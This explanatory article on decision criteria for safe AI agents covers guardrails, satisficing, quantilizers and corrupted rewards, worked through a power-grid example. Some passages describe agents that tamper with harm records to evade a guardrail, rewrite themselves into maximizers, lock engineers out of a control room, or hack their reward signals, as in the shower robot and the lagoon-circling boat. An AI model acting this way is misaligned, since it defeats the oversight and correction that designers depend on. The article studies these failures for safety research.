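To build the algorithm, they start with any standard learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every step, and make it request the answer only at randomly chosen steps. Then they add the check for unfamiliar situations, so that each remaining mistake carries little risk. They prove that the resulting agent, with no further changes, also earns almost as much as the mentor.

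This is surprising, because an agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn very little. The proof works because the agent never observes the payoffs, so its behavior can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Roughly, we can define a catastrophe as the agent leaving the course the mentor would have taken. If the total chance of leaving is small, the agent probably stays on course, and if it does leave, it loses at most 1 point per step. Regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret in catastrophe risk.

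The table gives the rates for both algorithms over a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

| | Added risk of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor | Reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, 1 dimension | 0.01 | 100,000 | – |
| Later algorithm, 1 dimension | 0.03 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| First algorithm, 10 dimensions | 0.52 | 720,000 | – |
| Later algorithm, 10 dimensions | 0.53 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

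The later algorithm asks fewer questions but takes slightly more risk. Both do badly in ten dimensions because the agent needs examples from every part of the space of situations, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of the mentor's past decisions so that it doesn't have to ask about everything. They also acknowledge that the agent has to measure similarity perfectly, while reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

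### Abstaining when there is no mentor

If many AI systems are in use, there may not be enough people to answer their questions. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can't ask for help. In each round it either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

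Such an agent must provably be cautious. When extreme situations are common enough, the average distance from the familiar situation can be infinite, and an agent that always acts in the first round can then have infinite expected regret. But caution can't solve every problem. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, acting even once might be disastrous, while never acting might mean giving up a point in every round.

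The algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the familiar situation, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains beyond it. For a million rounds, this distance is about 14. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm on average. If the reward falls by at most 1 point per unit of distance, no single action inside the region loses more than about 14 points, apart from random noise.

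The algorithm's average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but slowly. In one dimension the main term of the bound is

$$T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$$

An agent that never acts loses at most T points compared with the best policy. If we set the constants to 1, the bound doesn't fall below T until the agent has run for about 24 million rounds.

Sublinear regret is also a weaker guarantee than a small total risk of catastrophe. Liaw and Plaut point out that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds, T. Losing a million points ruins a run of a million rounds, but the agent could make up for the loss over a billion rounds. Running for longer would not make up for a destroyed power grid. The method also works only where doing nothing is safe.

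### Limits on probability and averages of the worst cases

When the designers do have probabilities, they can limit the chance of catastrophe directly. Overhaul has a 1% chance of catastrophe, while Tune and Leave alone have none. A 2% limit allows all three policies, and a 0.5% limit rules out Overhaul.

However, a 0.5% limit allows the agent to toss a coin between Overhaul and Tune, because the chance of a catastrophe is then 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%. The coin toss has an average value of 84.3, so an agent that maximizes expected value under this limit would toss the coin rather than choose Tune. Half the time, it would then install Overhaul, which the limit forbids when chosen directly. The designers can prevent this by applying the limit to each action after the coin has landed.

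They also have to count actual outcomes rather than averages within each world. If the design is faulty, the coin toss averages 15, which is above the cut-off of 10, so the average would hide the catastrophe, as with the earlier mixture of these two policies.

A limit on probability also doesn't account for how bad the catastrophe is. If a faulty overhaul had a value of −10,000 instead of 0, Overhaul would still pass a 2% limit. *Conditional value at risk* accounts for severity by averaging the results over the worst fixed share of cases.

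| Policy | Average of the worst 5% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 80 | 0 |
| Tune | 62 | 30 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 |

For Overhaul, the worst 5% of cases are the 1% in which the design is faulty and another 4% in which it is sound, so the average is (1 × 0 + 4 × 100)/5 = 80. By this measure, Overhaul is best if the designers average over more than the worst 2% of cases, Tune is best between 1.33% and 2%, and Leave alone is best below 1.33%.

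Averaging over the worst 5% of cases gives the same figures as taking the worst case over a range of priors that put the chance of a fault at no more than 20%. A fault has a 1% chance and so makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, which means that designers who use this average are in effect treating a 1% risk as a 20% risk.

A coin toss between Overhaul and Tune averages 59 over the worst 5% of cases, which is lower than either policy alone. The measure also responds to severity, because a value of −10,000 for catastrophe would lower Overhaul's average from 80 to −1,920. But if the share of cases averaged is larger than the chance of catastrophe, good results can still offset a disaster in the average. If a sound overhaul were worth 1,000, Overhaul's worst 5% would average 800, although the grid would be just as likely to fail. To prevent this, a designer has to use a smaller share or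 keep a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### Estimating the risk from the most cautious plausible theory

Both measures need someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions may underestimate the risk if the member with the correct theory expects harm and the others don't. Using the most worried member's prediction avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct one.

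Some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so the guardrail considers only the plausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts.

Suppose the grid agent has three theories about the new design.

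| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The design is reliable | 90% | 0.1% |
| The design has a minor weakness | 9% | 5% |
| The design has a serious flaw | 1% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.14%, which is below a 2% limit. If α is 0.05, the serious flaw isn't plausible enough to count, and the estimated risk is 5%. If α is 0.005, the flaw counts, and the estimate is 60%. The guardrail blocks the overhaul either way.

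Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the correct theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is at least the true risk for every action at every step. The correct theory therefore has to be on the list. If its prior probability is 1% and the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α has to be below 0.0005. But the result holds even if the agent's actions affect what it observes.

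Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game where an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a threshold sets off an explosion that ends the game, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent has to work out the average rewards, which depend on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

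With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often blew itself up. Values in the middle performed about as well as averaging over the theories. The guarantee is useful only when α is very small. There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding.

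Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since a theory that wrongly predicts harm can remain plausible for a long time. Also, a theory about when harm happens and a theory about when someone records harm make the same predictions until the records go wrong, and an agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. With a small enough α, both theories probably remain plausible until that happens, so the guardrail can block the first attempt if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

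### How risk adds up

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, even if the estimates are perfect. In the same experiment, Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that used the true risk of every option. The agent still often caused an explosion when the limit was 10% per action. If every action had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be about 93%.

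The same thing happens when many people use AI systems separately. Suppose 100 utility companies each install a different new design, and each design has a 1% chance of a fault that would destroy the company's grid. Each design passes a 2% limit, but if the faults are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one grid is destroyed. If the companies all install the same design, the chance of any failure is 1%, but a fault would destroy all 100 grids. The expected number of destroyed grids is one in both cases, so someone has to decide which is worse.

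To keep the total risk at or below 2%, a regulator could limit each of the 100 companies to 0.02%. This works whether or not the faults are related, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. An agent with no planned end date can use a limit that halves each year. If the limit were 1% in the first year and 0.5% in the second, the total risk would never exceed 2%, but by the eleventh year the agent could take a risk of only about 0.001%.

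Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use separate limits for each answer an AI system gives and for its whole deployment. They measure the added risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds and these increases add up, 1,000 answers raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. The real relationship may be more complicated, so designers have to show how the limit on each answer relates to the limit on the whole deployment. The paper suggests fixed limits per answer or a running budget, but leaves the details to future work.

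It also considers the danger that the system estimating the risk might itself be misaligned. Its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training error, before training starts. C limits how much training can increase that share. The argument for a small R is that a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in many cases at once. In an example about a mental health chatbot, a dangerous predictor would have to make 10,000 specific errors. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all.

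Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the assumption greatly affects the result. If one misconception about what harms people caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet give a designer a number to compare with a limit.

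### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed minimizing the probability of catastrophe instead of only keeping it below a limit. His rule, *maxipok*, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to do the most good impartially.

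In the grid example, the rule forbids Overhaul even if the chance of a fault is one in a billion, because Tune and Leave alone have no chance of catastrophe. It gives no reason to prefer Tune to Leave alone, although Tune is worth 30 points more if the design is sound.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok can recommend harmful choices. In one of its examples, governments can form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok recommends forming it because it lowers the risk of extinction. But if a future in which humanity survives without a world government is worth 100, forming one reduces the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

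The article separates the two effects with a formula. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value when there is none, x is the action and b is doing nothing in particular, then the change in expected value is

$$(P_x-P_b)\,K_b+P_x\,(K_x-K_b)$$

when a catastrophe has a value of zero. The first term is the benefit of a lower risk, and the second is the change in how good the future is if humanity survives. For the world government, these are +1 and −5. In the grid example, switching from Overhaul to Tune gives +1 and −30.4.

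Maxipok makes more sense if almost all futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because then little except the risk of catastrophe matters. Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in value. One argument for a sharp division is that any reasonably good civilization will gradually improve until it is close to ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is morally right and not care, and that very rich people might spend their resources on endless temples instead of on what is good. Groups with different values might also divide the resources, which would probably lead to a future between the two extremes.

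A defender of maxipok can still argue that the effects of most other actions fade over time, while extinction is permanent. But according to the article, decisions made this century about AI, world institutions or the ownership of space could also become permanent. On this view, reducing existential risk remains important, but improving these decisions can matter as much.

Whether the rule suits an AI agent also depends on how much the policies that avoid catastrophe differ in value. If they are all about equally good, the designers lose little by minimizing the risk and ignoring everything else. In the grid example, outcomes that aren't catastrophes range from 30 to 100, so the designers could lose a great deal.

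## Setting a level of performance that is good enough

A limit on catastrophe doesn't determine how much else the agent has to achieve. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people and animals usually stop searching once they find an option that meets a standard, their *aspiration level*, rather than look for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once they find one that is good enough.

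The level can come from a need. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, describe an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive, so it needs a feeding ground where it succeeds at least half the time. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, mention businesses that also aim for a required level instead of trying to find the best possible configuration, such as retailers who aim for a 90–95% chance of not running out of stock and cloud operators who promise to answer 99% of requests on time.

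### What has to reach the level

The designers of the grid agent have to choose a threshold and also say whether the agent's value must reach it on average, in every world, or with some probability.

| Requirement | Overhaul | Tune | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 35 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Average of at least 60 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| At least 25 in every world | Fails | Passes | Passes |
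| At least 60 with a probability of at least 95% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Only the requirement of 25 in every world excludes Overhaul, although 25 is the lowest number in the table. Raising the required average would exclude every other policy before Overhaul, which has the highest average.

Designers might also build the level into the agent's objective as a cap, so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding it. How the agent values gambles then depends on whether the cap applies to the average or to each outcome. Suppose the level is nine paperclips. A gamble with a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips yields ten on average, so it gets the full score if the average is capped. If each outcome is capped, the gamble is worth almost nothing.

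In the grid example, a cap of 60 on each outcome gives Overhaul an average of 59.4, Tune 59.7 and Leave alone 40. The agent picks Tune, because the extra value of a sound overhaul no longer makes up for the risk. With a cap above about 70.3, it picks Overhaul again. However, the agent is still maximizing its average capped value, so it might go to great lengths to raise its chance of reaching 60 from 99% to 99.9%.

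### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

An agent that accepts any policy above a set level seems less dangerous than one that always tries to get more. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong disputed this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers an agent that can rewrite its own code and needs an expected value of U to reach some level. An agent that maximizes U will do at least as well on average:

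$$E[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}]\;\ge\;E[U \mid \text{a satisficer for } U \text{ exists}]$$

If a satisficer has a plan that reaches the required level of performance, turning itself into a maximizer will also reach that level. When the plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very reliable way to forbid such rewriting.

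The argument shows that the criterion permits the change, but not that the agent will make it. An agent that already expects to reach its level has no reason to change, but one that expects to fall short may have one. In an example from the comments on Armstrong's post, an agent that needs an average of nine paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine or turn them down and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would wait for the ten and expects an average of 9, so the agent can reach its level only by changing.

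The argument also assumes that the level applies to the average that the maximizer tries to raise. If the grid's designers require at least 25 in every world, an agent that hands the decision to a maximizer of average value gets Overhaul and fails. Even this requirement limits only the results. If the surest way to keep the grid at 25 or higher is to lock the engineers out of the control room, the agent can do so and still pass, unless the designers' values count that as a loss.

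### Choosing from the top of an ordinary range

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that limits how far its behavior can depart from ordinary behavior. MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, describes it as a way to make satisficing precise.

1. The designers choose a *base distribution*, which gives a probability to each action. It might describe what human engineers would do.
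2. The agent ranks the actions by expected value according to its own goal, which may be wrong.
3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined base probability reaches a fraction q.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the best ten and pick one of them at random.

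The kept actions have a combined base probability of q, so the agent has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. If γ(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking it, then Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all the actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

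The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. This bound holds for every such cost at once, including harms that nobody has thought of. For example, suppose the cost is the chance that an action causes a catastrophe. If the base risk is one in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if all the dangerous actions rank in the top 1%, which could happen if the agent's goal rewards whatever makes them dangerous.

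Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee does better by the agent's own goal. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, and only that action caused harm, the expected harm would exceed the bound. A quantilizer raises the probability of the actions the agent ranks highest to this limit, which is the best any method can do within the bound.

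Suppose the grid's engineers, if they chose for themselves, would pick Overhaul 1% of the time, Tune 9% and Leave alone 90%. A quantilizer that ranks these policies by average value would choose as follows.

| | Engineers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Tune | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Leave alone | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Average value | 43.3 | 72.5 | 99 |
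| Chance of catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The risk rises by the full factor of 1/q both times, because Overhaul ranks highest. With q = 0.01, the agent behaves just like a maximizer. The designers therefore have to choose q by deciding how much added risk they will accept for a higher average.

Quantilizers also offer a reply to Armstrong, because becoming a maximizer is often a good way to reach a set level of performance but usually not a good way to quantilize. If engineers would hand the grid to a maximizer only one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000.

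### When the base distribution is not safe enough

The bound multiplies the base distribution's risk by 1/q. If the engineers have a 1% chance of destroying the grid, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100%, which guarantees nothing. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, makes this problem exact. Carey splits the agent's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent can calculate, and a hidden reward, which it can't. Suppose the hidden reward of the people the agent learns from averages at least −k, and no action has a hidden reward above c. The quantilizer's true performance is then on average at least

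$$E_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}$$

where the first term is the explicit reward it expects. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, hidden losses can lower performance by at most 10 points if c is 0, but by as much as 55 points if c is 5. To see why, suppose that 10% of people's actions have a hidden reward of −55 and the rest have +5. The average is only −1, because the gains almost cancel the losses. But the agent can see neither, and the 10% that it keeps may be exactly the harmful ones. If hidden gains have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee at all, and only pure imitation still has one.

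Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which an agent could exploit the explicit reward:

- A car had to reach a finish line, but its explicit reward was for being far to the right.
- A hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but its explicit reward was for leaning forward.
- A video pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its explicit reward was the score alone.

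Agents that maximized the explicit reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly by the true measure. The quantilizers did better than these agents. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did much better in the robot task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two.

This was surprising for pinball, the only task that meets the guarantee's condition. But the guarantee only sets a minimum for performance, and it applies to an ideal quantilizer. Carey's agents had to learn from samples of human play, and the best 10% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38 games.

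### Repeating the choice

The bound covers a single choice. Over 10,000 independent choices, a risk of one in 10,000 per choice gives about a 63% chance of failing at least once. For engineers whose risk is one in a million per choice, that chance is 1%.

A worse problem arises when the danger lies in a combination of choices. Suppose an agent sets 20 switches one after another. Engineers use each switch's two positions equally often, and one of the roughly one million combinations shuts down the grid. Engineers who set the switches independently have about a one in a million chance of shutting it down. A quantilizer with q = 0.5, applied to each switch separately, picks whichever position its goal ranks higher. If that goal is flawed and favors the dangerous position every time, the quantilizer is certain to shut down the grid, even though each setting is ordinary on its own.

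In general, n separate choices can raise the risk of such a combination by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{n}$$

With q = 0.01, this factor reaches a million after three choices. The designers would have to set q to about 0.955 to keep it at 100 over 100 choices, and the agent would then do little more than imitate the engineers.

The agent can avoid the problem by quantilizing over complete plans. If it ranks sets of 20 switch positions and keeps the top half, its risk is at most two in a million. But the number of possible plans doubles with every switch, and the agent has to predict how each plan would turn out. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to agents that act over many steps, but it assumes that the harms from different steps are independent. The 20 switches violate this assumption, because no single setting does any harm.

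### Aiming for a range of averages

A quantilizer still prefers actions that score higher. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes agents that don't maximize their main goal. The designers give the agent one or more quantities to track and a set of acceptable average totals, called the *aspiration set*. The agent succeeds if its average totals fall anywhere in this set. For example, the designers might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

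With a single quantity, the method is fairly simple. Before each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve. It then picks a candidate action and checks whether the target would still be within reach afterward. If the action would lead to too high an average, the agent randomizes between it and an action that leads to a lower one. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target for the remaining steps, so that the average over all possible results stays acceptable. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the target was achievable at the start. Their proof assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result and never returns to an earlier state.

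An upper limit on the target changes Armstrong's argument. If the grid agent has to average 60 and no more, becoming a maximizer fails, because a maximizer would choose Overhaul, which averages 99. But the agent can still reach 60 in very different ways.

| | Overhaul or Leave alone | Tune or Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the more ambitious policy | 33.9% | 67.6% |
| Average value | 60 | 60 |
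| Chance of catastrophe | 0.34% | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 28.5 | 14.2 |

The mixture of Overhaul and Leave alone amounts to running a maximizer about a third of the time. Since both mixtures meet the target exactly, the designers need a second criterion to choose between them.

Dima and colleagues suggest several. One is to prefer totals that vary less, which favors Tune here. Another is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. A third is to avoid states with a high *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. If an agent has one move left and each option leads to a different, certain result, this potential is the logarithm of the number of options. An agent that can set ten on/off switches at once has 1,024 options, so its potential is ten times that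 of an agent with one switch.

They advise against minimizing any of these measures because they want to avoid extreme optimization. Instead, the agent should choose at random but favor actions with better safety scores. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible when the agent has thousands of adequate actions and few are dangerous, but less plausible in the grid example, where one policy in three can destroy the grid.

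The designers can also include the chance of catastrophe in the aspiration set and require, for instance, an average of 60 and a risk of at most 0.1%. The agent could then choose Overhaul no more than 10% of the time. This is a limit on probability like those in the previous section, and it works only for catastrophes the designers can define in advance.

An upper limit can also lower performance without making the agent safer. Tune alone averages 69.6 with no risk of catastrophe, so an agent that aims for 60 gives up almost 10 points. The limit makes sense if the agent tracks a proxy and the designers suspect that very high scores would come from exploiting it. Dima and colleagues do not assume that more of any tracked quantity is always better.

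### Regret measured against a level

Agents that learn can also use a level as the benchmark for regret. Researchers have mostly studied this in *bandit problems*, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and its choices don't change what the options will pay later. If S is the level and $r_t$ is the average payoff of the option chosen in round t, then

$$\text{satisficing regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(S-r_t,\;0)$$

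The agent in the first section that earned 95 points a day instead of 100 has no satisficing regret if the level is 95 or lower. Payoffs above the level don't make up for payoffs below it. If the level is 0.9 and an agent uses an option worth 0.5 ten times, it adds 4 points to its satisficing regret, and later payoffs can't reduce that total.

A learning agent's ordinary regret generally has to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T, because the agent has to keep checking that it hasn't overlooked a better option. An agent that only needs a good enough option can stop checking. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) finds that regret can stay finite if the agent only has to be confident enough that its option is adequate. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) shows that regret can stay finite even without this allowance for uncertainty if the agent knows what level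 of performance is good enough. This contradicts an earlier claim that regret must grow logarithmically in that case.

A finite total shortfall rules out the behavior of the no-regret agent in the first section, which never stopped causing blackouts. If each day with an inadequate maintenance method falls 0.5 points short and the expected total is at most 50 points, the agent will use inadequate methods on at most 100 days on average, however long it runs.

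To achieve this, the agent has to keep monitoring the option it has chosen. It can't just test the options once and commit to one. Suppose the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing an option that falls 0.5 points short each round. Over a million rounds, the agent loses an average of 500 points from this mistake alone, and the loss keeps growing.

Feng and colleagues do this with SELECT, an algorithm that works in rounds of increasing length. In each round, the agent does the following:

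1. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, then picks at random one of the choices that the algorithm made.
2. It uses that option many times to collect data.
3. It continues with the option as long as a cautious estimate of its average payoff stays at or above the level. If the estimate falls below the level, the agent starts a new, longer round.

The cautious estimate for an option after n uses is its observed average minus $\sqrt{4\ln(n)/n}$. After 10,000 uses, the agent subtracts about 0.06, so an option that has averaged 0.95 meets a level of 0.85 but not 0.9.

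If some option exceeds the level, the total loss stays finite. For a typical learning algorithm, each round can lose roughly twice as much as the one before. But once the rounds are long enough, each has at most a 1 in 4 chance of being followed by another. Each round's expected loss is therefore at most about half that of the one before, and the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

If the best of K options exceeds the level by Δ, the total is roughly K/Δ, ignoring constants and logarithms. Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With ten options, a gap of 0.1 gives a total of about 100 points, and a gap of 0.01 gives about 1,000. A designer who sets the level just below the best achievable performance therefore loses most of the benefit of settling for less than the best.

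These are averages, and a single run might go much worse. Feng and colleagues show that SELECT can have too high a chance of a very large loss, and they modify it to make such losses much rarer while keeping the average finite. Neither version protects against a catastrophe, because bandit problems don't model lasting damage.

The guarantee also depends on the options staying the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that it fails in general if the payoffs change even once at an unknown time. If there are L periods between changes, and L is at least 2, the lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to

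$$L\,\ln T$$

If the agent knew when the changes would happen, it could start again after each one, and its regret would depend only on L. Without that knowledge, it has to decide whether a run of poor results reflects a real change or bad luck. In practice the added loss may be small, because ln T is only 1.5 times as large for a million rounds as for 10,000. Regret can still stay finite if one option is always adequate and no adequate option ever becomes inadequate. A power grid with aging equipment would probably not meet those conditions.

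### When no option reaches the level

If no option reaches the chosen level, satisficing regret grows in every round, whatever the agent does. For example, if the level is 0.99 and the best option is worth 0.95, even an agent that always picks the best option accumulates 400 points of regret over 10,000 rounds. The measure then no longer shows whether the agent is learning, so researchers go back to comparing the agent with the best option.

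By that standard, some agents cope well. SELECT keeps rejecting its candidates and returning to the ordinary learning algorithm, so its ordinary regret stays sublinear. Other agents never settle down. Shinriki and colleagues study a rule that always picks the option with the highest value of

$$n_i\,(\bar r_i-S)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried option i and $\bar r_i$ is its average payoff so far. When an option exceeds the level, this rule favors using it again. When every option falls short, the rule favors those that the agent has tried less.

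Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that even the ordinary regret of this rule stays finite if the level is halfway between the best and second-best options, since only the best option is then good enough. Their proof uses some approximations, which they support with simulations. To set the level there, a designer would need to know roughly how good the two best options are before the agent has tried them.

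If the level is too high, the same rule does badly. Suppose two options succeed 90% and 80% of the time and the level is 100%. The rule keeps the two options' total shortfalls about equal, so the agent uses the better one two-thirds of the time and the worse one a third of the time. Compared with always using the better option, it loses about 0.033 points per round forever, or about 333 points over 10,000 rounds.

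Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and a level of 100%. The regret of the fixed rule grew linearly. A version that lowers the level when the evidence suggests it is too high had much lower regret. However, the designers shouldn't lower the level in their own test whenever the agent lowers its level, because an agent that can't do the job could then pass.

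## Testing a criterion when the agent's goal is only approximately right

Applying any of these criteria correctly requires knowing how good each result is by the designers' true preferences, but an agent usually works from a proxy. Suppose the grid agent's proxy is its score in a simulation that can't reproduce a fault in the new design. In both worlds, the simulation gives Overhaul a perfect 100, Tune 70 and Leave alone 40. The table shows how Overhaul rates under each criterion.

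| Criterion | Calculated from the proxy | Calculated from true values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Picks Overhaul | Picks Overhaul |
| Maximin | Picks Overhaul | Picks Leave alone |
| Minimax regret | Picks Overhaul | Picks Tune |
| Average of at least 60 | Overhaul and Tune pass | Overhaul and Tune pass |
| Chance of catastrophe at most 0.5% | All three pass | Overhaul fails |

Neither maximin nor a limit on catastrophe protects against a disaster that is missing from the scores given to outcomes. Designers who choose these rules out of caution therefore also have to allow for errors in the goal itself. One way is to treat each goal that might be correct as a separate world and ask how well any agent could do across all of them.

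### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked this about agents that learn from rewards. They distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes there. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward. In another, a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

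"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures regret in true reward, against a policy that knows which rewards are corrupt. If the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same things, and therefore behaves the same way, in both.

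Suppose an agent could earn between 10 and 90 points over 100 steps in the first world. The range is the same in the mirror world, where an agent that earns G in the first world earns 100 − G. Its regrets in the two worlds are 90 − G and G − 10, which add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but its observations don't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

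Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they assumed no connection between the observed and true rewards. Their second result is more troubling. It assumes that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. Even then, with 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret approaches 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1.

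Even a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward can end up choosing the worst state. After visiting every state, it normally settles on a favorite. In some world that fits all its observations, that favorite is really the worst state, and the state that looked worst is really the best. This takes only two errors in the observed reward, and the agent never sees anything that would reveal them. But this is a worst-case result, and the same agent might do well in most of the worlds it considers possible.

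The agent can avoid being misled by false reward reports if it can learn about a state without being in it, for example from a person's evaluation or from stories. If at most two states give false reports, the agent can find any state's true reward by taking the majority of reports from five different states. Everitt and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear, as long as there are no traps. The majority vote corrects for a sensor that gives wrong readings only in certain places, but not for a person who is wrong about showers, because the agent will get the same mistaken evaluation everywhere.

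### Goals on different scales

Comparing regret across possible goals is also a problem because regret depends on the scale of each goal's values. Multiplying all of a goal's values by ten doesn't change how it ranks policies or gambles, but it makes every regret ten times as large. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, objects to plain regret for this reason.

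Suppose the two columns of the grid example stand for two goals the designers might have, instead of a sound and a faulty design.

| | Regret under goal 1 | Regret under goal 2 | Goal 2 multiplied by 10 | Goal 2 divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 0 | 40 | 400 | 4 |
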